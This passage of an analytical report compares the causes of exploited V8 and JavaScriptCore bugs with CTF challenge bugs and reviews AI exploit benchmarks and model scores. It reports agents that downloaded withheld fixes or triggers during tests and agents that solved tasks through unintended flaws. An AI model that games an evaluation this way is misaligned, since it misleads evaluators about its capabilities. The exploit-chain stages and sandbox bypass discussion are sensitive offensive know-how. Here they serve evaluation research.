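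Some differences come from the engines' designs. FTL starts from a converted form of the DFG's internal program, so a mistake in a step they share can affect both compilers. V8's Maglev and TurboFan have more separate code, and V8's developers had to change a function in each to fix the array-sorting bug CVE-2026-85046. The bad-time condition in CVE-2025-31277 is specific to JavaScriptCore, although every engine has to handle inherited array elements.

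The register bug is weaker evidence about design, because any compiler that produces machine code has to manage registers. One of V8's unconfirmed cases could be a similar bug.

The defenses an attacker faces after exploiting the engine bug also differ. V8 has its sandbox, while newer iPhones use pointer authentication, in which the processor checks a signature on certain pointers before using them. The 2019 exploits stopped when they detected an iPhone with this protection. Coruna and DarkSword include separate exploits to bypass it, so the attackers using them needed several bugs, starting with one in JavaScriptCore.

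### Count by class

| Class | Bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler: side-effect modelling | WebKit bugs 181867, 185694 and 191731 (all provisional) | 3 |
| Compiler: dependencies | CVE-2024-23222 | 1 |
| Compiler: code generation | CVE-2024-44308 | 1 |
| Runtime: layout records | CVE-2018-4438 (provisional), CVE-2025-31277 | 2 |
| Garbage collection | CVE-2025-43529 | 1 |
| Unknown or unconfirmed | CVE-2017-2505, CVE-2017-7064, CVE-2018-4442, CVE-2022-42856, CVE-2023-41993 | 5 |
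| Total | | 13 |

Only four of the 13 bugs have a cause confirmed by the fix. Another four have a provisional class based on Groß's short descriptions, and five have no class. Side-effect bugs could therefore make up between 3 (23%) and 8 (62%) of the 13. If Coruna's four other WebKit bugs were all in the engine, the range would widen to 18–71%.

A compiler was the faulty part in at least 6 of the 13 bugs (46%) and at most 11 (85%). These figures count CVE-2025-43529 by its faulty part, not its class. The table has no confirmed range errors, but any of the five unknown bugs could be one.

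The list is incomplete. Apple has marked other WebKit bugs as exploited, but finding the ones in JavaScriptCore would require checking each fix. For 2026, the list includes only disclosures from March. More than half of the 13 bugs, including all three side-effect bugs, come from a single collection that Project Zero analysed in 2019.

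## Comparing the two sets class by class

The V8 and JavaScriptCore counts add up to 42 exploited bugs, 27 of which have at least a provisional root-cause class. The class is known for 21 of the competition challenges and unknown for five, and one challenge, "Date", has no bug.

### The coverage table

In the table, a class is covered if at least one patch by an organiser makes the same kind of mistake that attackers exploited. It is covered in simplified form if the patches reach the same wrong state more directly, for example by deleting a check. Some classes are covered only by a reused real bug, and a class is absent if no classified challenge belongs to it.

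| Root-cause class | Exploited bugs (V8 + JavaScriptCore) | Competition patches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler: side-effect modelling | 5 (2 + 3) | 2 | Covered |
| Compiler: range analysis | 4 (4 + 0) | 5 | Covered |
| Compiler: dependencies | 4 (3 + 1) | 0 | Absent |
| Compiler: type inference | 3 (3 + 0) | 2 | Covered in simplified form |
| Compiler: omitted objects and writes | 1 (1 + 0) | 0 | Absent |
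| Compiler: code generation | 1 (0 + 1) | 0 | Absent |
| Runtime: layout records | 2 (0 + 2) | 1 | Covered in simplified form |
| Runtime: missing check | 0 | 7 | Covered, but with no confirmed exploited bug |
| Runtime: leaked internal value | 1 (1 + 0) | 1 | Covered in simplified form (provisional) |
| Garbage collection | 2 (1 + 1) | 1 | Covered only by a reused real bug |
| Parsing and bytecode | 2 (2 + 0) | 2 | Covered in simplified form |
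| WebAssembly types | 0 | 0 | Absent |
| Embedder boundary | 2 (2 + 0) | 0 | Absent |
| Unknown | 15 (10 + 5) | 5 | – |
| No bug | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 42 (29 + 13) | 27 | |

The classes, assignments and verdicts are original to this comparison, and no second coder has checked them. Specialists disagree about such assignments. *When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 241 serious bugs from four JavaScript engines into 15 root causes. Three security researchers labelled the bugs independently, and in the first round their agreement was only 0.51 (Cohen's kappa). It rose to 0.85 after they discussed the categories and labelled the bugs again.

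The verdict for parsing and bytecode is generous. Both exploited bugs were in V8's JavaScript parser, but one of the two challenges concerns saved bytecode and the other concerns reading WebAssembly files. If the JavaScript parser had its own row, the verdict would be "absent".

Of the 27 exploited bugs that were assigned a class, nine (33%) are in covered classes and eight (30%) are in classes covered in simplified form. Two (7%) are in the garbage collection class, and the other eight (30%) are in classes that appear in no competition patch.

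### How unknown causes could change the result

The verdicts depend mainly on the competition patches, so the 15 exploited bugs with unknown causes mostly affect how much each verdict matters. If all 15 were range errors, 24 of the 42 exploited bugs (57%) would be in covered classes. If all 15 were dependency bugs, 9 (21%) would be in covered classes and 23 (55%) in absent classes.

The row for missing checks would change the most. If all 15 bugs were missing checks in runtime functions, this class would go from no exploited bugs to 36% of the set, making it the most common class in real attacks as well as in competitions. That is unlikely, because several of the 15 plausibly belong to other classes. For example, CVE-2024-7971 may be a WebAssembly type error, and CVE-2025-6554 may come from V8's tracking of variables.

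If all five unknown patches belonged to the dependencies class, its verdict would no longer be "absent", and only four classified exploited bugs would remain in absent classes. But the little that write-ups reveal about these patches suggests that they belong to other classes. The verdict for WebAssembly types is the most likely to change, if "wherechall" involves more than an ordinary bounds error.

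### Where the sets overlap

The table supports the expectation that side-effect and range errors appear in both sets, while bugs in garbage collection, parsing, the embedder boundary and register handling are rare or absent in competitions. Side-effect and range errors make up a third of the classified bugs in each set (9 of 27 exploited bugs and 7 of 21 challenges). The four less familiar kinds account for seven exploited bugs but only three challenges. One of those three challenges reuses a real bug, and neither of the others involves the JavaScript parser.

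This expectation doesn't account for the dependency bugs. Attackers have exploited as many dependency bugs as range errors, yet none of the classified challenges contains a dependency bug. The usual limits of a contest don't explain their absence, because an organiser could probably create one with a short patch that deletes the line registering a dependency. Perhaps challenge authors have copied the range errors that made good challenges before.

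All nine exploited bugs in the covered classes date from 2021 or earlier, and seven come from two collections, the one Project Zero analysed in 2019 and the one it discovered in 2020. None of the 11 classified exploited bugs with CVE numbers from 2022 onwards is in a covered class. Five are in classes covered in simplified form, five are in absent classes, and one is a garbage collection bug.

Attackers may have moved on from side-effect and range errors, but the data are too limited to establish this. Another 12 exploited bugs from the same period have no assigned class, and CVE-2026-85046, the array-sorting bug, may be a side-effect error. Researchers also still find bugs similar to side-effect errors. *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 bugs from Google's v8CTF that V8's developers had fixed by the end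 of 2025. Each had a working exploit. In 12, a side effect or an internal change in the engine broke an assumption that other code still relied on. That category is wider than side-effect modelling because it also includes changes made by the garbage collector.

The classes that competitions neglect may be uncommon among real bugs too. Errors in managing memory and other resources, including garbage collection, account for 11.6% of the bugs that Ma and colleagues studied, and register handling falls under "Others". Their sample covers serious bugs whether or not attackers used them, and more than half come from V8 and JavaScriptCore. It also includes missing boundary checks as a separate cause, so the most common mistake in competitions does occur in real engines, although no exploited bug in the table is confirmed to have it.

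### Differences within a class

A competition bug and an exploited bug in the same class can still require very different work, and the size of the faulty code explains little of the difference. The patch that introduces the "V9" bug adds 11 lines and the one for "oob" adds 26, while the fixes for CVE-2020-6418 and CVE-2024-5274 each added one line.

The two sets differ more in how much other code a person has to understand. The V9 patch changes one step of the compiler, and a reader who knows that an object's layout can change knows most of what they need to understand the bug. Understanding CVE-2020-6418, also a side-effect bug, requires knowing how creating one object can change another. Such connections are typical of real bugs. Wong and colleagues found that in 31 of their 35 cases, one function or phase of the engine established a condition that another relied on or broke.

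Bugs also differ in how directly the first mistake leads to memory corruption. Ma and colleagues traced this for 75 bugs with a working demonstration or a documented exploit. In 32 of them, the mistake corrupted memory directly. In the other 43, it passed through several phases of the engine first, and 39 of those involved a JIT compiler. In CVE-2020-9802, for example, JavaScriptCore wrongly reused the result of an earlier calculation, which produced a wrong number. The compiler then calculated a wrong range from that number and removed a bounds check, so the compiled code accessed memory outside an array.

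Competitions include both kinds. The mistake in "oob" corrupts memory directly, while "Just-In-Time" has nearly as long a chain as CVE-2020-9802.

The simplified patches skip much of this chain. In 30 of the 43 longer cases, the damage occurred because the compiler removed a protection after an incorrect inference: a bounds check in 16 cases, a type check in 12 and a write barrier in two. "Turboflan" and "DeadlyFastGraph" apparently contain no such error, because the organisers removed the type check themselves. Players can learn from them what happens without the check, but not how an incorrect inference leads a compiler to remove it.

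The age of the challenge also matters for range errors. "Just-In-Time" and "Krautflare" predate 7 February 2019, when V8's developers hardened bounds checks, so both allow a route to memory corruption that later versions of V8 block.

Reliability depends more on the class of bug than on whether the bug is real or injected. The embedder bug CVE-2022-1096 was real but as predictable as the one in the challenge "oob". The two sets differ more in garbage collection, where the challenge "osu-v8" had to be solvable within 48 hours, while CVE-2021-37975 depends heavily on the state of the heap. None of the challenges classified here seems to depend on the timing of a compiler running on another thread, as the dependency bug CVE-2024-23222 does.

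Players usually see the faulty lines, and attackers who work from a public fix see them too. How much this helps also depends on the bug. Anyone who reads the patch for "Download Horsepower" can see that the code sets an array's length without checking it. After reading the fix for CVE-2021-30632, a dependency bug, even Mo was not convinced that the bug was a security problem.

### What fuzzing research found

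Researchers who test fuzzers have faced a similar question for years, because they need programs with known bugs, and injecting bugs is much easier than collecting real ones. A tool called LAVA injects them automatically. It finds input bytes that the program hardly uses, then adds a memory error that occurs when those bytes have a particular value.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested whether synthetic bugs resemble real ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, most of them from a bug-finding competition called Rode0day, for about 733,000 processor-hours in total. The LAVA tool had created most of the injected bugs, and people had added a few by hand. In one target, a small JavaScript interpreter, the fuzzers found 15 of the 17 injected bugs.

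The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them, partly because of where the bugs were. The researchers defined a program's main path as the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were on this path or one step away from it. Two real bugs that the researchers examined closely were at least two functions away.

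The experiment was partly unfair because most of the real bugs show up only with a memory-error detector, which the researchers had not switched on, and 17 needed command-line options that the competition did not use. In a later experiment by other researchers, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one of the programs. Bundt and colleagues still conclude that real bugs are harder to find, but they oppose abandoning injected bugs, which are easy to produce and reveal useful differences between fuzzers. They recommend placing injected bugs further from easily reached code and making the conditions that trigger them more complex.

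Making a bug look more complex doesn't always make it harder to find. In one example, the researchers made a bug depend on an equation with three unknown values. Several fuzzers set two of them to 0 or 1, which left only one to find.

The other approach is to put real bugs back into current code. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, did this with 118 bugs in seven widely used programs, and added code that records when a fuzzer reaches or triggers each one. They ran seven fuzzers for 200,000 processor-hours. In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers reached 74 of the bugs and triggered 43. They reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within ten seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. Reaching the faulty line can therefore be a small part of the work, which limits how much a competition patch helps the solver.

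Magma also shows how a narrow set of bugs can distort a comparison. It reports results for the same fuzzers on LAVA-M, an older test suite whose bugs are all of one type. In LAVA-M's largest program, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs and MOpt-AFL triggered one. On Magma's real bugs, MOpt-AFL was one of the two strongest fuzzers, and AFL++ did about as well as the original AFL on most programs. LAVA-M mainly measured how well a fuzzer could match fixed values in the input. A set of challenges dominated by missing checks could distort comparisons of people or AI agents in the same way.

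Real bugs can also be hard to reuse, because the code around them changes. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) describes an attempt to put 32 bugs from the Magma suite into recent versions of the programs. Undoing the original fix was enough for 17. The researchers got nine more to work by also undoing later changes, but they could not reintroduce the other six. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues updated the suite in *The Impact of Magma* (2026) and found that 57 of its 138 bugs no longer applied to the current code.

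A reused engine bug may therefore have the same root cause as the original but different code around it. The Dreamhack challenge, which also undid a hardening commit, combines old and new code that Chrome's users may never have run together.

Another tool, FixReverter, injects bugs by undoing common fix patterns, each confined to one place in the code. According to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), FixReverter's three patterns account for only 170 (21%) of the 814 real vulnerabilities its creators studied. Challenge authors who prefer short patches may be similarly limited in which real bugs they can reproduce, although nobody has measured this for JavaScript engines.

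These studies are about finding bugs, mostly in programs that read files. They don't show that real bugs are harder to exploit once found. Competition players don't normally have to search for the bug, so the results about location are of little use for understanding CTFs. The lesson about variety is more relevant, because a player or an AI agent can also become good at one type of bug.

### Exploit work that different bugs share

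The best argument for using competition bugs in evaluations is that most of the work of writing an exploit may come after the bug is triggered, when its cause matters much less. Once an attacker can read and write V8's heap, it makes little difference whether that ability came from a range error or a lost write barrier.

The benchmark described by Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, shows where the shared work begins. It divides the exploitation of V8 bugs into five levels:

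1. The script runs the faulty code.
2. The script triggers the bug, for example by causing a crash that the fixed version doesn't have.
3. The attacker gains primitives inside V8's heap, such as reading an object's address.
4. The attacker can read or write memory outside the V8 sandbox.
5. The attacker controls what the process executes.

The benchmark needs details of the particular bug, such as the lines the fix changed, to test the first two levels. It uses the same tests for the other three levels regardless of the bug. For example, the test for reading memory places a random secret at some address and checks whether the script can retrieve it.

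Evidence from attacks also supports the defence, since Glazunov and Groß both concluded that attackers could fairly easily replace one engine bug with another. KITCTFCTF's "Date" was still a challenge even though it had no injected bug.

But the defence doesn't cover the steps before the first primitive. In a real attack, someone first has to find the bug or recognise it in a fix. They then have to create the conditions that trigger it, such as discarded bytecode, a particular order of compilation or a garbage collection at the right moment. It may be hard to tell whether they have succeeded, since JIT bugs rarely cause crashes, as Lee and Brumley also found.

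The two sets only partly share the step from the first memory error to the first primitive. Ma and colleagues group their longer chains by whether they end in an out-of-bounds access, a type confusion or a use-after-free. Bugs with the same ending may need similar work at this step even if their causes differ. A player who has only used out-of-bounds accesses would still have to learn how to exploit a leaked hole or an object that the garbage collector has freed too early. For the eight exploited bugs whose classes are absent from the competition set, competition practice might help with this step and later ones, but it gives no experience with the mistake that causes the bug.

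Many competitions also omit some later steps of a real attack. A d8 challenge does not include Chrome's outer sandbox, and organisers can switch off the V8 sandbox as well. Practice on V8 also does not teach anyone to bypass pointer authentication on newer iPhones.

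## Testing whether the cause of a bug affects AI results

Some root causes may make bugs harder for AI agents to exploit. If so, an agent's score on one collection of bugs won't predict its score on a collection with a different mix of causes. The most direct test would give the same agent injected and real bugs of the same class, with the same information and defences. None of the evaluations below does this, but three use real V8 bugs, and their results give some idea of whether the cause matters.

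### Competition challenges in AI evaluations

NYU CTF and Cybench, two widely used test sets for AI agents, consist of competition challenges. Wang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists 200 tasks in NYU CTF and 40 in Cybench, but doesn't show whether either set contains a JavaScript engine with an injected bug. It is also unclear whether any competition challenges that AI laboratories use in their own tests include one.

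These sets therefore have no documented task with an injected engine bug, although they may contain one. Someone could check by searching the task lists for a patched build of d8 or JavaScriptCore. Until then, a high score on NYU CTF or Cybench is not evidence that an agent can exploit an injected engine bug, let alone a real one.

### Three benchmarks built on real bugs

The three benchmarks with real V8 bugs, all from 2026, are ExploitBench, ExploitGym and *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They differ in how much information they give the agent and in what counts as success.

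| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 bugs | 41 | 185 | 103 |
| Agent gets the fix | Yes | No, by default | No |
| Agent gets a trigger | No, but some fixes include a test | Yes | No |
| Other help | Short description | Short description | Source files to examine, kind of error |
| Success | Graded levels up to code execution | Code execution through the intended bug | A crash caused by the intended bug |
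| V8 sandbox | On | Off in the main runs | Depends on the bug |
| Limit | 300 turns per run, three runs | Two hours | 90 minutes |

Because of these differences, percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared. For example, an agent that crashes V8 passes in SEC-bench Pro but has reached only the second of ExploitBench's five levels.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on ExploitBench. For each of the four strongest models, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which it reached each level in at least one of its three runs. A turn is one round of thinking plus one action, such as running a command.

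| Model | Runs the faulty code | Triggers the bug | Gains a primitive inside V8's heap | Gets past the V8 sandbox | Executes its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview was an Anthropic research model that was not publicly available at the time. None of the eight public models executed its own code in these runs. GPT-5.5 came closest, on CVE-2024-2887, a type confusion in V8's WebAssembly code. It succeeded on that bug when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead of their standard software.

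Lee and Brumley report that the public models' results depended heavily on the kind of bug. Several models gained primitives from WebAssembly type confusions, but none gained them from bugs in V8's JIT compilers. Lee and Brumley point out that WebAssembly's type system is small and that the code involved in such a bug is usually in one place. To exploit a compiler bug, an agent has to work out how several optimisation steps interact and when V8 switches a function from interpreted to compiled code.

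Another reason agents score badly on compiler bugs at the second level is that the tests can miss a bug the agent has triggered. They check for a crash, a memory-error report or a difference in how the vulnerable and fixed versions exit. A compiler bug often produces only a wrong number, so an agent can trigger it without passing any of these tests. The tests for primitives don't have this problem, so the public models' failure at the third level is better evidence that compiler bugs are hard for them.

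For Mythos Preview, the kind of bug seemed to matter much less. Its 18 successes include six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs in what Lee and Brumley call the JIT-compiler family, and nine from an older "historical" group. Lee and Brumley conclude that the kind of bug largely stops predicting success once a model is capable enough.

The table shows a possible reason for this. Mythos Preview failed to gain a primitive on only six bugs, but on another 14 it gained one and then failed to get past the V8 sandbox. GPT-5.5 failed on 28 bugs before gaining any primitive. As the previous section argued, a bug's cause matters most before the first primitive. A model that usually fails at the sandbox will therefore show smaller differences between causes than one that usually fails earlier. The cause may still affect the stronger model, but something else stops it more often.

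There are other reasons to treat the conclusion with caution. Half of the 18 successes are in the historical group, whose label gives the bugs' age but not their causes, so it could contain many compiler bugs or none. The compiler family is also broader than its name suggests. Lee and Brumley's examples are Maglev, Ignition and explicit resource management, but only Maglev is an optimising compiler. Ignition is V8's interpreter, and explicit resource management is a JavaScript feature that cleans up resources when a block of code ends.

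The successes also vary between runs. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley's software sent the agent occasional messages, for example to tell it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 bugs with this coaching and 18 without it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports successes on 21 different bugs across the two sets, so 13 bugs were exploited in both, five only without coaching and three only with it. Because eight of the 21 bugs were exploited in only one set, a group total of three could easily have been one or five.

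Coaching had even larger effects on some public models. With it, GPT-5.5 gained a primitive from 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. Evaluators comparing bug classes therefore have to keep the software around the model constant.

Accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for its models but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. The discrepancy is important because the claim that the kind of bug stops mattering is based entirely on one Claude model's results.

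The bugs are also public, so a model may have read about some of them during training. Lee and Brumley's tests change memory addresses and other values between rounds, so an agent can't pass by copying an address from a published exploit. But it can still benefit from remembering how someone exploited the bug, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out. The problem is probably worst for the historical group, because people have had more time to write about older bugs.

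One of Mythos Preview's exploits shows that it doesn't rely only on published solutions. Public exploits for CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with someone who wrote an earlier exploit, and had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about this use of the technique. The bug's 2023 CVE number is hard to reconcile with Lee and Brumley's statement that all 41 bugs were reported in 2024 or later, so the benchmark's dates need checking too.

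### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate V8 bugs for ExploitGym and kept 185. With defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of them (21%), GPT-5.5 exploited 27 (15%) and GPT-5.4 exploited 15 (8%). No other model exploited more than three.

They then turned on the V8 sandbox and memory address randomisation, and reran each agent on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 17 again, GPT-5.5 solved three and GPT-5.4 solved none. The runs with defences are closer to the engine that people use, but the runs without them are more useful for studying root causes, because an agent that understands the bug is less likely to fail for an unrelated reason.

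Wang and colleagues don't break the V8 results down by cause, but they report that agents succeeded more often on bugs reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. They suggest that people tend to report more serious bugs, while fuzzers also find crashes that nobody can exploit. This could distort a comparison of causes. If fuzzers found most of the bugs with a particular cause, agents might do badly on those bugs because many of them can't be exploited.

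One case gives some information about a cause. GPT-5.4 exploited a bug in which Maglev assumed that a string method was always called on a string. The benchmark's trigger crashed only the debug build of V8 and produced an ordinary JavaScript error in the normal build. GPT-5.4 worked out that the bug depended on the kind of object the method was called on, and found a way to make the normal build read memory out of bounds. The bug's classification as a type inference error is provisional because the available account describes the agent's work but not the fix.

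That result is a check on the ExploitBench finding that public models gained no primitives from compiler bugs. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5, yet it gained a primitive from a compiler bug when it had a trigger and the defences were off. Google's fuzzer had reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended. Public models could therefore exploit at least some compiler bugs under easier conditions. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4 no longer reached code execution on this bug.

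ExploitGym also shows why an evaluator has to check which bug an agent used. Across its 898 tasks, which also cover the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended bug for 157. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended bug for 120. In the other cases, the agents often found a more useful flaw while studying the one they had been given. An evaluator who only counted flags would attribute those successes to the wrong root cause.

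### SEC-bench Pro

SEC-bench Pro tests an earlier stage. The agent is told which source files to examine and what kind of error to look for and crash to produce, but it doesn't get the fix or a trigger. It must find the bug by reading the code, because the instructions forbid fuzzing. Besides the 103 V8 bugs, the benchmark has 104 from SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 137 from the Linux kernel.

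GPT-5.5 solved 49 of the V8 tasks (48%) and 46 of the SpiderMonkey tasks (44%), compared with 77% of the Linux tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how indirectly a script reaches an engine bug. A program can call the Linux kernel directly, but a script has to put the engine into a particular state, for instance by making it compile a function or create objects with a certain layout.

The second-best model on SpiderMonkey, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 29 tasks, nine of which GPT-5.5 had missed. Together the two models solved 55. On V8, Opus 4.6 solved 23 tasks, only two of which GPT-5.5 had missed. It ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks and solved 61% of the 36 it finished. Time limits could therefore make a class of bugs that takes longer to trigger look harder than it is.

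The way a benchmark confirms a trigger can also favour some bug classes. Many benchmarks accept a trigger only if it crashes the vulnerable version and the fixed version exits cleanly. That rule would have rejected 31 of GPT-5.5's 49 V8 solutions, because a fixed engine can still stop with a harmless error. Accepting any crash in the vulnerable version would have credited GPT-5.5 with 58 solutions, nine of them for the wrong bug. Lee and colleagues instead used a language model to compare the evidence from the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions. They checked its decisions by hand and found no mistakes on the two browser engines.

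SEC-bench Pro's bugs carry labels such as type confusion, out-of-bounds access and JIT miscompilation. Most of these describe symptoms, and Lee and colleagues don't report success rates for each label.

### Scores of newer models

These experiments used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones score much higher. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Penligent, a security vendor, reproduces more of OpenAI's results:

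| Test set | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, internal set for June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym, all tasks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, all tasks | 85.4% | 79.1% |

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI measured the highest cyber scores without the safeguards in the released product. It also gives ExploitGym scores for two Anthropic models, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

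ExploitBench divides its five levels into 16 smaller steps, and Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard gives the average share of these steps that a model completes. If OpenAI used the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol could have scored 78.5% while executing its own code on far fewer than 78.5% of the 41 bugs. A score of 100% would mean code execution on all 41, whether the score is the average share of steps completed or the share of bugs on which the model executed code.

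If the score is right, Astra succeeded on every kind of bug in ExploitBench, so its results can't show whether some causes are harder for it than others. That comparison needs bugs on which the model sometimes fails.

The internal set for June–August 2026, which presumably contains newer V8 bugs, meets that condition. Astra scored 61 percentage points lower on it than on the public set, and Sol scored 67 points lower. The models may have learned about the public bugs during training, or the newer bugs may be harder or have a different mix of causes. The published percentages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

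OpenAI's scores also can't be combined with those in the benchmark papers. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, while the papers report 13% (120 of 898 tasks) and 58%. The ExploitGym score nearly doubled for a model with the same name, so the conditions or the scoring must have differed. Neowin also reports scores of 39.5% and 69.8% for the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. None of these newer results is broken down by cause.

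### Matching the benchmarks to root-cause classes

ExploitBench groups its bugs mainly by subsystem, the part of V8 where they occur. Classifying them by root cause also requires knowing which assumption failed. The table shows how much of this information has been published.

| Published group or case | Possible root-cause class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, WebAssembly type confusions | Probably WebAssembly types | Mythos Preview executed code on 6; several public models gained primitives |
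| ExploitBench, JIT-compiler family | Any compiler class; possibly parsing and bytecode | Mythos Preview executed code on 3; public models gained no primitives from JIT bugs |
| ExploitBench, historical | Any | Mythos Preview executed code on 9 |
| ExploitGym, the Maglev bug | Type inference (provisional) | GPT-5.4 executed code with defences off |
| ExploitGym, other V8 tasks | Unknown | Mythos Preview solved 38 V8 tasks in all |
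| SEC-bench Pro, V8 tasks | Unknown | GPT-5.5 triggered 49 of 103 |

The clearest AI result for any bug class is for WebAssembly types, where public models did well. But the coverage table in the previous section has no exploited bug and no competition patch confirmed for that class.

Readers can't identify any AI results for garbage collection bugs or for the dependencies class, which has four exploited bugs and no competition patches. Some of the benchmarks' bugs may well belong to these classes, but the published groupings don't show whether any do.

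ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro also include bugs in the V8 sandbox itself. These don't fit the coding scheme, which covers the mistakes that first let an attacker corrupt V8's heap. Exploiting a sandbox bug shows that an agent can escape the sandbox, much as solving KITCTFCTF's "Date" does. Evaluators should report sandbox bugs separately so that they don't raise the apparent success rate of any root-cause class.

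Most of this information could be recovered. Lee and Brumley have published ExploitBench's code and containers, and each task includes the fix. Two people could assign a class to each of the 41 bugs and recalculate the existing results. This would take much less work than a new benchmark, because the expensive runs are already done.

### Bugs that the benchmarks leave out

Even a complete list of causes would not make the benchmarks representative of the bugs that attackers use. All three run V8 as d8 or a similar stand-alone program, so they cannot include bugs that need the rest of the browser, such as the two exploited bugs in the embedder boundary class, CVE-2021-30551 and CVE-2022-1096. None of them includes a JavaScriptCore bug, so they provide no direct evidence about Safari's engine.

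Each benchmark also needs bugs that its developers can reproduce. Wang and colleagues dropped 218 of their 403 V8 candidates (54%), although all 403 came with a trigger and a known fix. SEC-bench Pro started with 450 V8 security reports and kept 103 (23%). Its developers removed reports without a trigger or a linked fix, those that did not concern the engine itself, and those they could not reproduce. Neither paper reports the root causes of the discarded bugs.

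The losses probably don't affect all classes of bug equally. For example, Mo's test for the garbage collection bug CVE-2021-37975 runs in an endless loop, but ExploitBench stops a script after 60 seconds. ExploitBench also credits a primitive only if it works in all three test rounds, each with a different heap layout. Bugs that depend on the garbage collector or on another thread are therefore less likely to enter a benchmark, and an agent is less likely to get credit for exploiting those that do.

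The source of the triggers has a similar effect. Google keeps ClusterFuzz's test files private, so for those bugs Wang and colleagues used the tests that V8's developers published with the fixes. Groß noted that Google had begun to leave such tests out of some security fixes. If the developers leave out tests mainly for the bugs that seem easiest to exploit, the collection will miss those bugs.

Search terms can also change the mix of bugs. To build SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues searched Chrome's bug reports for serious V8 flaws and added separate searches for sandbox escapes and WebAssembly type confusions. The number of WebAssembly bugs in their set will partly reflect that choice. ExploitBench took its bugs from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which, judging by its name, may over-represent bugs with existing exploits.

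The benchmarks and the exploited set also differ in the dates of their bugs. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are limited to bugs from 2024 onwards, apart from the discrepancy over CVE-2023-6702. In the exploited set, 16 V8 bugs from before 2023 have a confirmed or provisional class, but only three later ones do. The benchmarks therefore cover the years for which the causes of real attacks are least known.

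Finally, in all three benchmarks, the agent knows that a bug exists and has some indication of where to look. Someone searching for a zero-day has neither advantage. During the SEC-bench Pro runs, the agents happened to find two previously unknown bugs in V8, one of which let a script escape the V8 sandbox and earned a $20,000 reward. They also found a SpiderMonkey bug that someone else had already reported. These results show that agents can find new engine bugs, but not how often they would do so without a list of files to examine.

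Agents with internet access can look up information that a test is meant to withhold. In early runs of the Linux tasks, they downloaded the official fix or the original trigger for some bugs. Lee and colleagues repeated those runs offline but describe no offline reruns for V8 or SpiderMonkey, so it is unclear whether those results had the same problem.

### How little a small class can show

Dividing a few dozen bugs among 13 root-cause classes leaves very few in each. If an agent fails on all three bugs in a class, its true success rate on such bugs could still be quite high.

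Let *p* be the chance that the agent solves a bug from the class, and assume that this chance is the same for every bug and that the results are independent. The chance of failing on one bug is 1 − *p*, so the chance of failing on *n* bugs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which complete failure would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

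For three bugs, the limit is 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. An agent that solves 60% of bugs of this kind would fail on all three about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

| Bugs tested, none solved | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |

The same calculation applies to perfect scores. An agent that solves all three bugs in a class could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%. Astra's reported 100% is based on 41 bugs, so its true success rate on similar bugs is at least 93%, but the lower limit for any one class of those bugs is much lower.

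Repeated runs don't increase the sample size, *n*. Three attempts at one bug show how reliably the agent solves that bug, but little about other bugs in the class. Variants of one mistake also add little information. For example, an agent that understands CVE-2021-30551 will probably understand its variant, CVE-2022-1096.

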